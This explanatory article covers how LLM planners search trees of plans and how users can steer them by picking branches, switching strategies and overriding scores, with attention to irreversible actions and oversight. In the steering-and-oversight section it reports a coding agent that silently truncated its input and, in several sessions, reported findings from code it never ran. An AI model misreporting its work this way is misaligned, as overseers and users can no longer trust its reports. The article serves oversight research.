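# Human steering of an AI planner's tree search: choosing branches, overriding scores, and what this does for oversight

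## How a language-model planner searches a tree of plans

A planning agent is a program that works out a sequence of steps towards a goal. Many current planning agents get the steps from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For a goal like "find the main themes in these customer comments", the model might propose extracting keywords, then grouping them, then labelling the groups. Some agents have the model write several competing versions of the plan, store them in a branching record called the search tree, and use a search algorithm to pick which version to develop next. A few interfaces display this tree and let the user pick the branch to develop, change the scores that guide the search, or add and delete steps. Each control acts on one part of the search, so its effect depends on how the search uses that part.

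### One plan or several

The simplest way to plan with a language model is to ask for the whole plan at once. The model then writes the steps in order, basing each on the ones before it. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, points out that a model working this way commits to each step as soon as it writes it, so an early error often carries through to the final answer.

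In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured how early GPT-4 fails at the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They had the model write out its intermediate steps. About 60% of the attempts had already failed after the first step, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24.

"Tree of Thoughts" keeps several partial solutions at once. In the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one possible first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The program prompts the model for several such steps, has the same model rate each one as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", keeps the five best and repeats the procedure for the next step. GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 hard games this way, against 4% when it wrote a single chain of steps. Keeping only the best candidate at each step still gave 45%, so a good part of the gain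 came from comparing candidates, even without keeping several of them.

Yao and colleagues used two simple methods to search the tree and left more advanced algorithms to others. Later in 2023, Zhou, Yan and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*. Their nodes recorded the agent's actions and what the environment returned, such as a web page or a test result. They noted that returning to an earlier step is easy when working in text, because the program only has to paste the earlier text back into the prompt. Pasting text back can't undo an action such as sending an email, and Zhou and colleagues kept to tasks where going back is feasible.

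The same contrast holds for agents that operate websites. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) describes agents that list all their actions before they begin. If a page differs from what the plan assumed, such an agent fails or has to plan again. Other agents choose one action at a time, looking at the new page before the next choice, and discard the options they didn't take. A tree-search agent keeps those options, each with a value, and can return to them.

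A planner of this last kind has two parts, which Sharon separates clearly. A search program holds the tree, chooses where to work next and tracks progress. The language model answers one prompt at a time and retains nothing between prompts. This division lets a user intervene. The tree is ordinary data in the search program, so a user can change an entry between two calls to the model, and the search continues from the changed entry.

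### One cycle of the search

The goal is at the root of the tree. Every node below it is one proposed step, and a path from the root down to a leaf is one complete plan. Monte Carlo tree search builds the tree by repeating a cycle of four operations until the time or money runs out. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the algorithm to Rémi Coulom's work on computer Go and to AlphaGo, the Go program that made it prominent. Researchers use a version without an opponent for planning with language models.

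The cycle begins with selection. The program starts at the root and moves down, choosing one child at each level by a fixed rule, until it reaches a leaf.

The next stage is expansion. The program sends the language model the goal and the steps on the chosen path, and asks for possible next steps. The model, called the generator in this role, usually returns only a few, which become new child nodes. They are a small sample, because there are far too many possible next steps to list, and Sharon notes that expanding the same node again gives different children. The sample can also be less varied than it looks. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026), which describes a system that operates a computer through screenshots and clicks, found it necessary to filter out near-duplicates. If one child already clicks the download button, the program rejects another that clicks the same button two pixels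 away.

The third operation gives each new node a score. A Go program traditionally does this by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won, and this randomness is why the method is called "Monte Carlo". A plan for analysing customer comments has no such ending that a program could reach without heavy computation. *GLIDE* (2026) notes that recent systems sometimes replace the playout with a learned or heuristic estimate. Planners commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that rates a node against a written criterion, such as whether the step follows logically from the one before. In *VIDEE* (Lee, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a text-analysis planner whose search tree users can edit, LLM judges score every new child, whereas the original algorithm would play out only one, picked at random.

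Replacing playouts with a judge's ratings makes the search practical but changes what a score means. A playout's score records a win or loss under the rules of the game, while a judge's rating is an estimate of how good a step is before anyone has carried it out. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that tree search is most effective when the final result can be checked reliably, as code can with unit tests. Most plans in everyday language can't be checked that reliably.

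Designers have tried to make the ratings steadier. Tang and colleagues note that when a model scores options one at a time, minor changes in the prompt can shift the scores unpredictably, so their judge rates all the children of a node together, relative to one another. Zhou and colleagues ask for the rating only after the environment has responded to the step, so the model can base it on more than its own predictions. They also add a second component to the score that measures how consistent the model's proposals are with one another.

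Backpropagation completes the cycle. The program passes the new score up to every ancestor of the new node, as far as the root. Each node stores two numbers, the sum W of all scores that have passed through it and the count N of its visits. When a score r arrives, the program adds r to W and 1 to N. The node's value is the average W/N. Wu (2026), in *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?*, writes the same update in a form that shows its effect more directly:

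new mean = old mean + (r − old mean) / N

Here N is the count after the visit. Each new score moves the average towards itself, but by less as visits accumulate. A first step that scored highly on its own therefore loses value if all the steps that can follow it turn out to be poor. This is the algorithm's main benefit to a planner, because the value of an early step often depends on later steps that have not been generated when the judge first scores it.

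Some systems don't average the scores. Agent Alpha instead passes the highest score found so far up the tree. Tang and colleagues argue that in computer use a slight difference in one operation can decide the outcome, and that an average is too slow to reflect this. But when a system uses the maximum, a node's mistakenly high score stays with all its ancestors, however badly later steps score.

### Choosing where to go next

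The rule for selection has to settle a conflict. If the program always develops the branch that looks best, it may never learn that another branch, with one unlucky early score, was better. If it spreads its effort evenly, it wastes most of it. The standard compromise is UCT, short for "Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees". At each level the program computes the following value for every child and takes the child with the highest:

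UCT = W/N + c · √(ln N_parent / N)

W is the sum of the scores that have passed through the child, N is the number of times the search has visited it, N_parent is the number of visits to the node above, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the child's average score. The second is a bonus that shrinks each time the search visits the child and grows slowly as the search visits its siblings. The designer sets the constant c, which controls the weight of the second term.

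The greedy rule drops the bonus and takes the child with the highest average, W/N. It is the same as UCT with c set to zero.

Take a root with 10 visits and two branches below it, with c = 0.5.

| | Visits (N) | Sum of scores (W) | Mean (W/N) | Bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 6 | 4.8 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| Branch B | 4 | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.08 |

Both rules choose A. A scores 0.80 to B's 0.70 under the greedy rule and 1.11 to 1.08 under UCT, where B's larger bonus narrows the gap. If c were above about 0.72, UCT would choose B instead.

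The two rules soon choose different branches. Suppose the search expands a node under A and the new step scores 0.60. A now has 7 visits and a mean of 0.77, and the root has 11 visits. A's UCT value falls to 1.06 while B's rises to 1.09, so UCT selects B on the next cycle. The greedy rule stays with A because A's mean is still higher than B's 0.70. If every further step under A also scored 0.60, A's mean would fall below B's after seven such scores, counting the first, and the greedy rule would then leave A.

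### Where explicit trees are in use

As of 2026, researchers use explicit tree search in several kinds of agent. Agent Alpha, for example, uses it to operate a computer. It completed about 77% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and did significantly better than methods that use a similar amount of computation to run whole attempts separately and pick the best.

In machine-learning research, agents write a program that trains a model, run it, read the result and try to improve it. AIDE, a well-known early system, arranges the attempts in a tree and greedily expands the best one. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model is the reference baseline on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past data-science competitions, and earns medals in 16.9% of them. A later system, MLEvolve, can build on solutions from distant branches, which turns the tree into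 a graph.

In systems that search over programs, each node holds a complete candidate program, and each child is a revision of its parent. The answer is the best single node, whereas in a tree of plan steps it is the best path. Scores also differ, because they come from running the program and measuring the result.

Program search works in a similar way on optimisation and mathematics problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has language models propose changes, tests the results and feeds the best into the next round. New programs descend from older ones, so the history of a run branches, although the population is not strictly a search tree.

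Tree search is popular, but it is uncertain how much the tree itself contributes. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, all using GPT-5.4. The best agent, a four-stage tree search, had a mean improvement of 0.193 on a normalised scale, while an agent that kept any change that improved the result scored 0.192. The agent that used UCT came last. The agents also differ in their prompts and memory, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the selection rule. It does fit a pattern Zou and colleagues found across tasks, that greedy search tends to do well where small changes often help and broader search tends to do well where improvements are rare.

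Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, held the model, hardware and 24-hour budget fixed and changed only how the agent picked the next attempt to build on. Performance was about the same whether the agent always continued from the latest attempt, selected greedily, used a UCT-type rule or started fresh every time. The largest gap was 2.7 percentile points, small enough to be due to chance.

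*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares program-search methods on 40 programming-contest problems, with the same limit for each method on tokens read and written. Short, independent rounds of refinement did at least as well as the tree searches. One tree search, AB-MCTS, can either refine a program or write a new one at every node. It put about 40% of its nodes directly under the root, and the average depth of its tree was 0.8. A user looking at that tree would have seen many separate attempts and hardly any long paths.

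Many capable agents now leave no explicit search tree. Brilliantov and colleagues also let a coding agent work in one continuous session, with a few tools and no outer program to organise the search. With the open model GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5% of competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the more elaborate systems they tested. MLEvolve had the higher average only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and the uncertainty ranges for medals overlapped. They read the session records and found that the agent was still searching. It built one general solution, tried variations on it, kept introducing unusual techniques and concentrated on performance towards the end.

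Wei and colleagues' 2025 survey describes how developers use tree search to find good lines of reasoning and then train models on them, so that the models learn to produce similar reasoning without the search. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) reports one such case, in which a tree of runnable solutions supplied example runs for training a comparatively small agent.

An agent that deliberates in this way still weighs alternatives, but they are spread across its reasoning, its working files and a long log, so a user has no scored node to select. With the strongest models, then, better results are a weaker argument for an outer search tree than they were in 2023. Another argument is that the tree gives a person something to inspect and change, but this needs its own evidence.

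### Steering and oversight

Steering means any user action that changes what the search does next. It is easy to confirm. If a user clicks branch B, for example, we can check that the next expansion takes place under B. Oversight requires a person to notice that the system is going wrong and be able to correct it before the agent acts on the faulty step. A user who clicks B out of curiosity steers the search without overseeing it, and may make the plan worse.

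In a preliminary experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 2,000 news articles to Claude Code, a coding agent running the now old Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, to analyse. In one session the agent joined the articles into a single text and cut it off at a million characters without warning, so the analysis covered only 500 to 700 articles. In three of six sessions that called for a multi-step analysis, the agent did not run the code it had written and reported findings as if it had. Those rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the difficulty of noticing such errors does not depend on the model's age. In a search tree, the step that lost the articles might appear as a node labelled "extract entities", and the label would be the same with or without the cut. A user could select that node, lower its score or delete it, but would still need a count of the articles to know that anything was wrong.

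## Choosing which branch to expand and how the search proceeds

VIDEE gives users three controls over the order of the search. Users can pick the next node to expand, change the rule the program uses to pick nodes, and choose whether the search runs on its own or stops after each step. These controls don't change the steps and scores already in the tree.

### Picking nodes, switching strategy and pacing

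When the user picks a node, that choice replaces the selection stage of the cycle, and the program expands the node and runs the other stages as usual. Lee and colleagues highlight the node selected for expansion, the newest nodes and the path with the highest value so that users can see where the search is working.

The strategy switch has two settings, "Balanced" (UCT) and "Exploit" (the greedy rule). In the earlier example, branch A had a mean of 0.80 and branch B had a mean of 0.70. Suppose each expansion adds one visit and every new step scores exactly its branch's mean, so the means don't change.

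| Expansion | Visits to A | Visits to B | UCT value of A | UCT value of B | Balanced expands | Exploit expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4 | 1.110 | 1.079 | A | A |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 1.093 | 1.087 | A | A |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 1.079 | 1.094 | B | A |

The table shows the visit counts and values under Balanced. UCT expands A twice more, then switches to B once B's larger bonus outweighs A's 0.10 lead in mean value. If the search continues this way, B gets three of the first nine expansions. The greedy rule compares only the means, 0.80 and 0.70, so it always chooses A.

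Switching strategy changes the rule but keeps the visit counts, so the search can suddenly change direction. For example, after ten expansions on Exploit, A has 16 visits and B still has four. If the user then switches to Balanced, B's bonus is so large that the next four expansions all go to B.

The visit counts also limit the effect of a single manual pick. Suppose the user picks B once, the program counts this as an ordinary visit, and the search then continues on Balanced. B's bonus is now smaller, so UCT selects A for the next four expansions. After these five expansions, A has ten visits and B has five, the same as without the pick. The pick only moves B's turn forward, unless the new step under B scores better or worse than expected.

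Under Exploit, the search returns to A immediately after the user picks B. With scores between 0 and 1, one new step can't raise B's mean above 0.80, even with a perfect score. Raising it that far takes at least three picks, with new scores averaging more than 0.93. A user who wants to develop B under Exploit therefore has to keep picking it by hand.

Pacing is the simplest control. In streaming mode, VIDEE adds steps continuously, and in step-by-step mode it waits for the user after each one. If the user lets the search continue after every pause, it follows the same rule as in streaming mode. But the pause gives the user time to intervene before the next expansion, for example by picking a different node. In streaming mode, the search may have already built several more steps on a bad one by the time the user notices it.

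Stepping takes more of the user's time, and whether people look carefully during the pauses is a separate question.

### Leaving every choice to the user

*iToT* (Boyle, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive version of Tree of Thoughts in which the user makes every choice. The user enters a task and can add an example of a good solution and a criterion for judging steps. The model proposes and ranks possible next steps, and the interface displays between two and five. The search continues only when the user chooses a step to continue from or writes a new one. There is no automatic mode, but Boyle and colleagues list one as future work.

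The interface shows the path the model rates highest in green and the path the user is developing in yellow, so the user can compare their choices with the model's ranking. It also stacks steps that express the same idea, so that several versions of one suggestion don't look like several options.

The ranking is only advice about which step to take next, but it can still limit the user's options. The model can generate more steps than the interface displays, and one setting displays only the highest-ranked ones. If the ranking is wrong, the user may never see the best step. Another setting displays a random selection instead.

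In one case study, a student has to prove that if a graph is not connected, its complement is connected. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and it is connected if there is a route along the lines between any two points. Its complement has the same points, with lines exactly where the original has none.

The student had first considered two points with no route between them in the original graph. No line joins these points there, so one joins them in the complement. But this does not cover two points that do have a route between them in the original. For those, the proof needs a third point from a separate part of the graph. Both points have a line to this third point in the complement, so there is a route between them.

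iToT offered the student two ways to begin, and the model ranked the incomplete approach first. The student recognised it from the failed attempt and chose the other option, which was right.

Boyle and colleagues did no controlled test. Their demonstration shows that a user can know something the ranking misses, but not how often this happens or how often users reject a top-ranked step that was right. They also made no comparison with an automatic search, which might have tried the incomplete approach, found that it led nowhere and gone back to the other option. iToT used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and current models are very unlikely to need help with this exercise.

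Choosing a branch by hand has a different purpose when the right answer depends on the user. In another of the three case studies, a user plans a holiday in Barcelona and accepts the top-ranked suggestion for the first day. A better model could make better suggestions, but it would still have to find out what the user likes.

### When the order changes the result

The order in which the program expands branches doesn't affect the plan it returns if the tree is fixed and the program searches all of it and returns the path with the best score. In a fixed tree, every node has the same children and the same score whenever the program reaches it. Under these conditions, manual picks, Balanced and Exploit would all return the same plan, apart from ties.

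Planners rarely search the whole tree, because it grows too quickly. VIDEE adds only two children at each expansion, but a full tree of five-step plans would still need 31 expansions and contain 62 steps. Three models rate each step on three criteria, so the full tree would need 558 ratings. With five children per node, the tree would have 3,125 five-step paths.

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that operates websites and searches before each decision, with up to 20 expansions and five children per node. They varied the expansion limit on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark built on copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. Their GPT-4o agent completed 24.5% of the tasks without search, 32.0% with up to five expansions and 37.0% with up to 20. Extra expansions were still raising the success rate, so it mattered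 which branches the agent expanded.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of order more directly, using trees in which every node has a fixed but hidden reward. A player uncovers one node's reward at a time, moving outwards from nodes already uncovered, and is scored on the highest reward found. Some branches are traps whose rewards rise early and then hardly improve, while the good branches start low and keep rising. With enough moves, any order would find the best node.

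With 36 moves, GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum reward on one such tree, while a simple rule that picked nodes at random, but favoured those whose parents had high rewards, reached 94%. With 60 moves, GPT-5 reached 77% and the rule 97%. The tree and rewards were the same for both, so the difference came from the order in which they uncovered the nodes. GPT-5 is now an old model and the tree was designed with traps, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current planners, but the mechanism is still relevant. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that models often committed to a branch soon after entering it and followed it down, even when it was a trap. Some VIDEE users also preferred to finish one path first, which gives them a complete plan early but carries the same risk.

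In most planners, the tree isn't fixed, because each expansion only samples the possible next steps. Searching a branch more therefore gives the model more chances to propose something good there. In systems where the model is also given results from other branches, the order of expansion can change its proposals, because it has different information when it writes them.

VIDEE users can also stop the search at any time by selecting a path and moving on to execution. If they stop after ten expansions, they will probably have one or two long plans under Exploit, or a wider choice of shorter ones under Balanced.

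Choosing which branch to expand next redirects the search's effort but doesn't change the scores already given. If a judge has overrated a step in branch A and the user expands branch B instead, B gets a chance to develop, but the step in A keeps its score. A program that returns the highest-scoring path may still return the one through A. In VIDEE, the user can avoid this by selecting the final path by hand, but then the error is corrected by that selection rather than by the choice of which branch to expand.

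Better choices about which branch to expand can improve the search only to a limited extent. When Koh and colleagues replaced the model's estimates with the benchmark's own check of whether the task was complete, success rose from 37.0% to 43.5%. Even with perfect recognition of a finished task, the search failed on more than half of the tasks because it never reached a successful state within its limits. A user might do better than this check, which gives no credit for partial progress, but a user who only picks nodes still depends on what the model proposes.

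A language model can also choose which node to expand. In *TreeFlex*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue against both fixed rules and separate scores for each node. They point out that a score rates a node on its own, although the node's usefulness changes as other branches turn up new evidence. In their system, the model reads a short summary of every saved node, picks a node and writes an instruction for what to do there. It then works from that node without seeing the details of the other branches.

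After training, a small model working this way answered 48.8% of the questions on a difficult research benchmark. The same base model, also trained but keeping everything in one continuous record, answered 41.5%. The two setups also differ in what the model has to hold in memory, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better choices of node.

Li and colleagues also point out that the useful decision is often a node together with a plan for what to do there, which applies to people as well. A manual pick in VIDEE sets where the program works, but not what the generator looks for. If the user picks a node because the plan needs a way to handle duplicate comments, the model may propose two steps that have nothing to do with duplicates.

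### When expanding a node has real effects

In a text planner such as VIDEE, expanding a node only writes proposals. Nothing happens to the data until the user selects a plan and runs it, so a bad pick wastes some time and a few model calls. In an agent that operates websites, expanding a node may click a button or submit a form, so choosing which node to expand can authorise an action.

Koh and colleagues' agent expands a page by carrying out up to five actions that the model proposes, and the resulting pages become its children. If a user could choose which node to expand, each choice would authorise up to five actions, most of which would not be part of the final path. The agent would finish these actions before their results appeared in the tree, so a pause after each expansion would come too late to stop them.

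To return to an earlier page, the program resets the website and repeats the actions that led to that page, because the browser's back button can lose text that the agent has entered. The reset works because the benchmark runs on copies of websites that the researchers control. Real websites usually can't be fully reset. Koh and colleagues give the example of placing an order, and say that agents in real use will need restrictions on such actions. One option is a classifier that predicts which actions are irreversible and stops the search from expanding them.

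Changing a node's score doesn't undo an action the agent has already taken. If the agent has placed an order and the user then gives that node a score of zero, the search will move to another branch, but the order will still exist.

Effects that a reset could undo also cause trouble if the program doesn't undo them before trying another path. Zhang, Qian and colleagues note in *VisualTreeSearch* that changes to a website stay in its database when the agent goes back and tries another path. If the first path adds a camera to the shopping basket and the second starts with the camera still there, a judge may credit the second path for something the first did. The order of the search then affects the scores, which can't happen when the nodes are only text and the judge rates each one independently.

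Zhang and colleagues therefore restore the site before each new path. Restarting the software container that held their test site took 50 seconds, so they built a service that resets the site's database directly in two seconds. A user switching between branches by hand would hardly tolerate a 50-second wait each time.

VisualTreeSearch displays the tree beside a live view of the browser and a log of the agent's actions. Users can set up a search and watch it, but Zhang and colleagues describe no control for redirecting it once it is running.

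Going back is easier when an agent's changes are confined to files. When TreeFlex works on software, each node stores a snapshot of the code, and choosing the node restores that snapshot. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a more general tool, a file system that gives each branch its own version of the files. It copies a file only when a branch changes it, so creating a branch takes less than 0.35 milliseconds even in a folder with 10,000 files. An agent can discard a failed branch without affecting the others.

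When a branch succeeds, the agent can commit it, which applies its changes to the shared files. The other branches that started from the same point then become invalid because the files they are based on have changed. Before the commit, a user could move freely between the branches, so the commit is the natural point to ask for approval.

This protection covers only files. Wang and Zheng state that network activity and other external effects remain when the agent discards a branch. They suggest delaying external actions until the commit, but leave this to future work.

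### Delaying or simulating irreversible actions

One approach on real websites is to delay risky actions. The agent in *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes temporary changes, such as opening a menu, from lasting ones, such as submitting a form. It scores possible actions before carrying them out and keeps them in a queue. It prioritizes safe actions early in the search and puts off destructive ones until there is a good reason to take them. An interface built on this queue could ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it.

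After a destructive action, WebOperator marks all earlier states as invalid and continues the search with the current page as the new root. If a user were steering such a search, the interface would need to show that the old branches were no longer available. Otherwise, the user might pick an earlier node, believing the agent could still return to it.

Destructive actions are hard to recognise beforehand. WebOperator uses a simple test that flags any press of the Enter key and most button clicks, with exceptions for labels such as "back" and "search". After the action, it checks what kind of request the browser sent to the server. About 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive, so if an interface asked for approval each time, nearly two thirds of the approval requests would be false alarms. The test can also miss destructive actions on unusual pages, in which case the interface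 wouldn't ask for approval.

Dihan and colleagues also measured what each part of their system added, on 155 web tasks with GPT-4o. Without tree search, the agent completed 54.84% of the tasks. Basic tree search lowered this to 51.61%, and adding special handling of destructive actions and faster backtracking didn't change it. Their new rule for choosing the next action then raised it to 58.71%, or 11 more tasks. Adding a check that first tests backtracking in a separate browser tab brought the full system to 60.00%.

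These differences are small and come from a small set of tasks, but they fit the argument about order. The agent gained most from the tree when it had a better rule for choosing what to do next. Unlike UCT and the greedy rule, that rule is based on whether an action is reversible as well as how promising it looks.

Another approach is to predict what an action would do before taking it. The predictor is called a world model, and it can be a language model. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe the result of each possible action. A judge scores the descriptions, and the agent carries out only the action with the best score. The other branches exist only as text, so expanding them has no effect on the website.

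Gu and colleagues compared this with search on the real pages of VisualWebArena, using GPT-4o throughout. An agent that took one action after another completed 17.6% of the tasks, the simulating agent 23.6% and the tree-search agent 26.2%. The simulating agent needed far fewer real actions than tree search. On the shopping site, it averaged 4.5 actions per task instead of 11.4 and finished in three minutes instead of 13. It also worked on live websites, where they could not run the tree-search agent because it needs resets.

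A user risks little by choosing a simulated node, but its predicted result may be wrong. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) measures this with a matching test. A judge reads a predicted result and picks which of two real pages it describes, the one the action led to or one that a different action led to. The judge picked the right page 49.4% of the time with predictions from GPT-4o, no better than guessing, and 80.8% of the time with predictions from a smaller model trained for this purpose.

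The better predictions also improved the agent's choices. When GPT-4o proposed five actions and chose between them directly, it completed 21.82% of the tasks in a web benchmark. With the trained model's predictions beside the actions, it completed 28.48%. A user would probably benefit from the same information, since a description of what will change is more informative than "click Save". But about one in five predictions still failed the matching test, so an interface should clearly label them as predictions.

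Accurate predictions don't guarantee better decisions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let models try actions in a simulator first. In the game, navigation and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its results were correct. Most models still did worse on average with access to it, with the GPT-5 family as the exception. Across all tasks, including questions about images, some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases.

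Qian and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to how the models decided when to simulate and how they interpreted the results. An interface could run a simulation before every action, so the model would not have to decide when to request one. Someone would still have to interpret the results, and requiring simulation sometimes made performance worse in Qian and colleagues' experiments.

Simulation can also show that none of the proposed actions is suitable. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) points out that many agents must still carry out one of them, which can do irreversible damage. Its proposed system uses feedback on the simulated results to revise the actions before the agent takes any. A user who can only choose between branches has the same problem and needs a way to reject them all before the agent acts.

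## Overriding scores and rewriting the scoring criteria

Expanding a different branch doesn't change the judge's score for an overrated step, but VIDEE also lets users change scores themselves. On any node, a user can click the icon for one of the three criteria (complexity, coherence and importance), enter a new rating and add an explanation. Users can also rewrite a criterion's definition.

A program can handle such changes in at least four ways:

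| Operation | What changes at once | What changes later | In VIDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one recorded score | The averages of the step and its ancestors | Nothing more | Users can revise scores, but the effect on the averages is unclear |
| Fix a branch's value | The value of that branch | New scores no longer move it | Not described |
| Give the correction to the judges as an example | Nothing | The judges' later ratings | Yes |
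| Rewrite a criterion | Nothing | The judges' later ratings | Yes |

Lee and colleagues explain that the search resumes on the edited tree, but not how a revised score affects the averages already stored in it. The calculations below show how a program could replace a score or fix a value, but VIDEE may work differently.

### Replacing one recorded score

In the earlier example, branch A has six visits and a mean of 0.80, branch B has four visits and a mean of 0.70, and c is 0.5. If all six of A's scores were 0.80 and the user changes one to 0.20, the program subtracts 0.60 from A's sum. This lowers the sum from 4.8 to 4.2 and the mean to 0.70.

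If A had 60 visits, the same edit would lower its sum from 48 to 47.4 and its mean only to 0.79. The program divides the change by the number of visits:

new mean = old mean + (new score − old score) / N

| Visits to A and B | A's mean after the edit | UCT value of A | UCT value of B | Balanced expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.08 | B |
| 60 and 40 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.87 | A |

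Before the edit, Balanced would have expanded A in both cases. In the small tree, the edit makes the two branches' means equal, so Balanced expands B twice and then alternates between the branches, as long as new scores match the means. In the large tree, Balanced still expands A next. An override therefore has more effect early in a search, which is a practical reason to pause after each step.

The edit also has less effect higher up the tree. Suppose the step is a leaf with one visit, and its parent has three visits and is directly under A. The leaf's mean falls by 0.60, the parent's by 0.20, A's by 0.10 and the root's by 0.06. The program has to make all of these changes, because if it only replaces the number on the leaf, the user sees a lower score but the search still chooses between A and B as before.

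This dilution is reasonable when one late step is bad and the rest of the branch is sound. But it makes the correction too weak when the first step is bad, because all the later steps build on it. One of VIDEE's criteria is whether a step follows logically from the one before, so steps that follow well from a bad beginning can keep their good scores. After 60 visits, correcting one score leaves 59 others that may have the same fault.

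VIDEE users edit one criterion at a time, which can make the effect even smaller. Suppose the program averages the three criteria and each is scored 0.80. Cutting one to 0.20 lowers the step's score to 0.60, and A's mean at six visits falls only to 0.77. Balanced still switches to B, which scores 1.079 to A's 1.076, but Exploit stays with A.

With averaging, an override has at least some effect on A's value. In a system such as Agent Alpha, which passes the highest score up the tree, lowering one of six equal scores would leave A's value at 0.80.

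### Fixing a branch's value

The program could instead set A's value to 0.20 and keep it there, whatever scores arrive from below. Balanced would then return to A only when A's bonus had grown enough to make up the difference. If B's mean stays at 0.70 and N is the number of visits to the root, this happens when

0.20 + 0.5 · √(ln N / 6) > 0.70 + 0.5 · √(ln N / (N − 6))

A's bonus grows so slowly that the condition does not hold until about 1,100 root visits. Lee and colleagues report that a complete tree in VIDEE has 80 nodes on average, so a fixed value of 0.20 would in effect be a ban.

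The exact number matters a great deal:

| A's fixed value | Root visits before Balanced returns to A |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.40 | 76 |
| 0.20 | about 1,100 |

A user who enters 0.60 delays A by eight expansions. At 0.40 the search might return to A near the end, and at 0.20 it never will in a tree of this size. The user can't tell this from the numbers alone. Under Exploit, all three values keep the search from returning to A for as long as B's mean stays higher.

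Exploit also keeps expanding A if the user fixes its value at 0.95, even if every new step there scores 0.10, because backpropagation can no longer revise that value. Fixing a value makes sense when the user knows something that later scores can't reflect, for example that the company doesn't allow customer comments to leave its own servers. If the user only suspects that a step is weak, it is better to let new scores change its value.

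A formula from Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MASTER*, could provide a middle course. In their search, a language model gives each new node a score and states its confidence in that score. The node's value is then

value = confidence × first score + (1 − confidence) × mean of later scores

The same formula could combine a user's override with later scores. Suppose the user gives A 0.20 and the later scores average 0.80. With a confidence of 0.1 the value is 0.74, with 0.5 it is 0.50, and with 0.9 it is 0.26. Later scores can still change the value, but the weight of the user's score doesn't shrink as visits accumulate. Gan and colleagues also make the bonus smaller when confidence is higher, so a low score entered with high confidence would lower the branch's priority by reducing both its value and its bonus. They didn't test the formula with scores from people.

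### Correcting the judges

Replacing a score or fixing a value corrects only one place in the tree. If the error comes from a misunderstanding, the judge will probably repeat it on other nodes. VIDEE therefore adds the user's explanation to the judges' prompts as an example for later ratings. If a user lowers the importance of a sentiment-analysis step and explains that the texts are neutral product specifications, the judges can use that explanation when rating similar steps in every branch.

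The judges may also apply the example too widely. If part of the collection turns out to be customer reviews, sentiment analysis may be useful there, but the example could still lower its score. Lee and colleagues don't report whether the judges' ratings moved closer to the users' after such corrections. They warn that they haven't rigorously compared the judges with human judgement, and advise against reusing the judges elsewhere.

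Rewriting a criterion also affects all later ratings, because VIDEE inserts the definition into the judges' prompts. This is useful when the definition itself causes the mistake. For example, optional or peripheral steps score lower under VIDEE's importance criterion.

Lee and colleagues had a reasoning model compare VIDEE's unaided plans with plans by experts. The model often judged the expert plans better because they summarised long documents first, so that the text would fit into a language model's input. VIDEE's plans often had no such step. A user could add to the importance criterion that a step is essential if it keeps texts short enough to process, and this one edit would apply to every later node. But it wouldn't change the generator's separate prompt, which is to use as few steps as possible, so the generator may never propose the summary.

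Adding an example or a new definition does not change the scores already in the tree unless the program asks the judges to rate those nodes again. Until it does, the tree mixes scores given under two standards. Suppose a correction makes the judges stricter, so that every new step scores 0.20 lower than it would have before. New steps under A now score 0.60 and new steps under B would score 0.50, so A is still better by the new standard. But after six more expansions, A's mean has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70, the same as B's, and the search may leave A simply because all four of B's scores were given before the change.

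Rating the whole tree again would prevent this. A tree of 80 nodes needs 720 ratings, at nine per node. Lee and colleagues report an average cost of half a US cent per expansion, which covers two new nodes and all their ratings. At that price, re-rating the whole tree would cost at most 20 cents. The program would need to preserve the user's overrides when it re-rates the tree.

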